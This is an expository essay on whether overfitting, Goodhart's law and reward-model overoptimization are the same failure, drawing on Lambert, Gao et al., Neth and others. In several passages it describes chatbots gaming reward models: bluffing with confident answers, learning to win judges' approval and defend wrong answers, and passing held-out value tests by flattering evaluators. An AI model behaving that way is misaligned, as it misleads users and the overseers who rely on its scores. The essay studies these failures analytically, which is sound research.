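### The same failure, a special case or a different failure

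Sohl-Dickstein treats overfitting as the model for proxy failure in general, in schools and markets as well as in machine learning. A commenter on *Tests make creating AI hard*, a forum post about incentives for AI researchers, goes further and writes that overfitting "is the same thing as goodhart's law". Another commenter replies that one mechanism behind the law resembles overfitting, but the law is broader because its standard examples include adversaries who try to break the proxy.

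The University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes how researchers turned a measure of AI safety into a public challenge, which gave entrants a reason to look for loopholes that would raise their scores without making anything safer. The researchers revised the measure for the next year's challenge and tried to find its loopholes before the entrants did. Scoring more entries with the old measure would not have closed any loopholes.

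Gao et al. and El-Mhamdi and Hoang take a middle position by treating overfitting as one kind of Goodhart failure. In overfitting, the proxy is a model's score on a finite sample, and the goal is to do well on new cases too.

Nathan Lambert separates the two failures more sharply in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the statistical survey with the same title). He writes that in overfitting, training accuracy improves while held-out accuracy gets worse, but both measure the same task. In overoptimization, the model does improve on the proxy, but the metric "was never quite right".

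A metric can be wrong for more than one reason. Lambert gives two examples of overoptimization. In one, a chatbot writes long, confident answers that are no more helpful. In the other, it repeats rare words because the reward model accidentally learned to score them highly. Comparisons that included those words could correct the second error, but more comparisons by the same raters would not remove their preference for confident answers.

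Lambert himself lists overfitting of the reward model as one possible source of error. He illustrates overoptimization with an experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on each half of their comparisons. The two models' scores measure the same task on different data, which is how he describes overfitting. So a chatbot can overoptimize a reward model that is wrong because it overfitted. More data would then help, even though the chatbot hasn't memorized anything.

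### What a special case can teach

If overfitting is one kind of Goodhart failure, whatever is true of all Goodhart failures is true of overfitting, but other Goodhart failures need not share all of overfitting's properties. Similarly, antibiotics cure bacterial pneumonia but not viral pneumonia.

Applying results about proxies in general to overfitting can be useful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the goal and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, selection weakens the correlation between proxy and goal extremely slowly. Suppose image classifiers differ in true accuracy with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a test of 10,000 pictures measures accuracy with a typical error of 0.5 points. Even among the best one in 5 billion trillion classifiers, test score and true accuracy would have a correlation of about 0.7. That may help explain why the ImageNet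 and Kaggle tests held up so well after years of being used to choose between models. The result covers only the choice between finished models, and training a model on the test pictures could produce much larger errors.

Sohl-Dickstein's remedies depend on reasoning in the other direction, from overfitting to everything else. He claims only that some of them may transfer. An analogy is a reasonable way to find ideas to try, but it can't show that they will work. For that, we have to check whether the new case meets the assumptions behind each remedy. Stopping when held-out error rises, for instance, assumes that held-out error tracks the goal.

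Similar curves don't show that two failures have the same cause. Gao and colleagues point out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy simulations produced overoptimization curves very similar to those in Gao's experiments. In Gao's experiments, training the proxy on more comparisons reduced the fall in the gold reward, but in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the proxy leaves out something people value, and it isn't fitted to a sample that could be enlarged.

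### What the comparison has produced

The analogy's most precise contribution is an inequality about selection bias. Researchers often analyse the same data several times and let earlier results decide what they look at next, which statisticians call adaptive data analysis. The results they select tend to look better than they are. Aouad and colleagues trace the growth of reward with the square root of the KL divergence to Russo and Zou's 2016 analysis of this bias.

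The same argument covers both problems. Suppose each of many scores contains an error that averages zero and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Someone who picks a score without looking will get an average error of zero. If the errors influence the choice, the average error in the chosen score is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the errors and the choice, a measure of how strongly the choice depends on them. With $N$ options, $I$ can't exceed $\ln N$. For the company that tested 1,000 equally good chatbot versions on 100 questions each, $\sigma$ is 0.05. The formula therefore limits the winner's average score to 69 thumbs-up out of 100, and the actual average is about 66.

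Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, between the joint distribution of choices and errors and the distribution they would have if they were independent. If we replace mutual information with the divergence $K$ between a trained policy and its starting policy, we get $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the limit on gold reward that Aouad and colleagues prove.

The formula also limits how far a policy can exploit a proxy's errors. If those errors have a $\sigma$ of 0.5 under the starting policy and the KL divergence is 2, training can raise the average error by at most 1. This limit holds whether the errors come from a small sample or from raters who like confident answers, because the proof is about selection and doesn't use sample size. But more data shrinks $\sigma$ only when the errors come from sampling.

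The comparison has also encouraged people to keep some measures out of training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* extends this practice from data to proxies for alignment, arguing that some proxies are better held in reserve and others better used in training. For example, a company with both approval ratings and expert fact-checks might get a more accurate chatbot by training on both, but it would then have no independent way to check the chatbot's accuracy.

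The reserved measure can reveal a specification error only if it is a different kind of measure from the proxy, whereas ordinary held-out data is deliberately the same kind of data as the training set. The original post in *Tests make creating AI hard* suggests that if a system does better on such a measure than researchers expected, they should revise their understanding of what they are trying to build. The post contrasts this with treating the measure as a test, where a surprisingly good result gives nobody a reason to change anything.

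Pessimism about untested options also came from the statistics of limited data. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data has suitable coverage. This pessimism lowers the scores of answers that are rare in the data, so it hardly affects confident mistakes that raters often see and consistently prefer.

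### What it has cost

The analogy's harms are harder to document than its benefits, since companies rarely publish why they chose the wrong remedy. But the analogy does make some mistakes easier.

The analogy can lead a company to buy more data of the same kind when that won't solve the problem. Suppose the chatbot company finds that users are less happy than its reward model predicted, diagnoses overfitting, and raises its number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000. If limited data is the problem, the square-root law of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the achievable gain will rise by about 12%, ignoring constants. If the problem is that raters reward bluffing, the new comparisons will train the reward model to match that preference more exactly.

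Another mistake is to trust held-out scores. A commenter on *Tests make creating AI hard* describes overfitting as over-optimizing a proxy, says that a test set will reveal it, and proposes testing an AI system's values on ethical problems kept out of training. Such a test would catch a system that had memorized its training problems. But a system that had learned to tell its judges what they wanted to hear would pass if the same people judged its answers in training and in the test.

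El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a different reason to distrust tests on fixed datasets. They found that strong Goodhart can appear even in a simple simulation where an algorithm's recommendations change a user's preferences. A video site that tests a new algorithm on last year's clicks can't find out what users will like after a year of following the algorithm's recommendations.

People can also mistake success at the wrong task for poor generalization. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026) says people use "benchmark contamination" for training data that overlaps with a benchmark, and "benchmark overfitting" for deliberate optimization for one by developers. Contamination is closer to overfitting in the usual sense, because a model that has memorized the questions will do worse on new ones. But a model trained on thousands of similar questions may do just as well on new ones. It has learned a real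 skill, though a narrower one than the benchmark is meant to measure, so developers need a broader benchmark and not just new questions.

The models that Wen and colleagues trained had also learned to win approval, and they succeeded with new judges. An engineer who saw this as poor generalization might add passages on more subjects to the training data, and so produce a model that could defend wrong answers on all of them.

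The analogy has probably done more good than harm for learned reward models, where limited data does cause some of the error. It has been less useful for schools, markets and published rules, where sampling error is often a small part of the problem. The remedies Sohl-Dickstein proposes for them mostly work, if they work, by changing incentives.

### Whether overfitting has a definite meaning

All these judgements assume that we know what overfitting is. Ben Recht, who led the project that rebuilt the ImageNet test, disputes a standard explanation of it. For squared error, a model's average error on new cases splits into three parts:

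$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is how far a model's predictions are off on average across possible training samples, and variance is how much they change from sample to sample. Textbooks often say that complex models trade one for the other, because their flexibility reduces bias but makes them react more to the particular sample. *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* (Recht, 2025) points out that the equation splitting expected error into bias and variance is always true, but nothing in it forces one term to rise when another falls. For example, a bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too high on average and also varies by 2 kg between weighings is worse on both counts than a good scale.

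If there is no necessary trade-off, a simpler model isn't a reliable cure even for overfitting, which leaves less to transfer to other fields.

Other writers disagree about the definition of overfitting. The philosophy abstract *What is overfitting* finds two notions behind the many types of overfitting in the literature, one of which concerns model simplicity. Suzen (2017), in *Understanding overfitting*, quotes Andrew Gelman's definition, in which a complicated model has overfitted if it predicts worse, on average, than a simpler one. By that definition, a complicated model that does far better on its training data than on new cases has not overfitted unless a simpler model predicts the new cases better.

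People also use the word "overfitting" for causal mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention research on "observational overfitting" in reinforcement learning, which they consider closely related to causal Goodhart.

This variety of meanings is a bigger problem for people who say that proxy failure is overfitting than for people who deny it, because a claim that two things are the same needs a definite meaning for both. The objections to the analogy depend on whether unlimited data of the same kind, from the same source, would remove the failure, not on the word "overfitting".

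A textbook definition in artint.info's *Overfitting* makes a similar distinction. A learner overfits when it relies on patterns that appear in the training examples but not in the test examples or in the world the data came from. By that definition, the asthma rule wasn't overfitting, since asthmatics in the held-out records also died less often.

The textbook's example is a website meant to show the restaurants future customers will like best, based on ratings of one to five stars. A restaurant with a single five-star rating might top the list by luck, and more ratings would correct that. But if a restaurant gave a free dessert to anyone who left five stars, more ratings would only confirm its place at the top.

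The question about unlimited data still requires some judgement about what counts as the same source. If the chatbot company's source is one team of raters, the team's preference for long answers is a specification error. If the source is all possible raters, and most don't share the team's preference, that preference is a sampling error that a larger and more varied team would reduce.

### Whether proxies are to blame

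If the problem is optimizing too hard, the kind of error a proxy has might not matter. The philosopher Neth comes close to this view in *Against Proxy Optimization*. He accepts that proxies help people make decisions when the true goal is too complicated to measure, but he argues that under plausible conditions, maximizing any fixed proxy that leaves out part of the goal eventually does harm.

Neth builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which everything the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum, but he finds their condition for harm unsatisfactory. In his example, the goal is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Someone who maximizes happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That total is lower than the 6 they had if they began with 3 units of each, but higher than the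 4 they had if they began with 2 of each.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds for both starting points, so it can't distinguish harm from improvement. It also rules out any goal with a worst possible value, although a proxy can surely do damage under such a goal too.

Neth's alternative, Actual Balance, requires that something the proxy ignores is currently above its minimum, and that every possible state in which that thing is at its minimum is worse than the current state. This holds when someone starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, but not when they start with 2 of each. When it holds and optimization settles on the proxy's maximum, the result is worse than doing nothing.

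He also measures how far a proxy falls short of the best possible outcome. The best total in the example is about 6.64, and maximizing happiness alone falls about 2.4 units short of it. Finding and maximizing the true goal would be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 2.4 units of value.

Neth's argument limits the comparison with overfitting even further. His main model contains no data and no uncertainty, so unlimited data couldn't improve the result. But the source of a proxy's error is still relevant. If a proxy includes everything that matters and is wrong only because the sample is small, enough data makes it safe to maximize. Neth's theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes the proxy leaves something out.

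The source of the error also matters for the remedy Neth finds most plausible, "chill optimization". People optimize the best proxy they have, stop if true value starts to fall, and look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much. Neth concedes that even this can be hard to tell, because the harm may come late or have some other cause. If the error came from sampling, held-out data would provide the warning, but if the proxy leaves out a feature, someone has to look at the feature itself.

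Neth applies the same reasoning to tests of machine intelligence. When an AI system passes one, sceptics often reply that the test didn't measure what they meant by intelligence, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. He thinks the sceptics are often right to ask for a different test, because the old one was only a proxy. Someone who treated the result as overfitting would instead write new questions for the same test.
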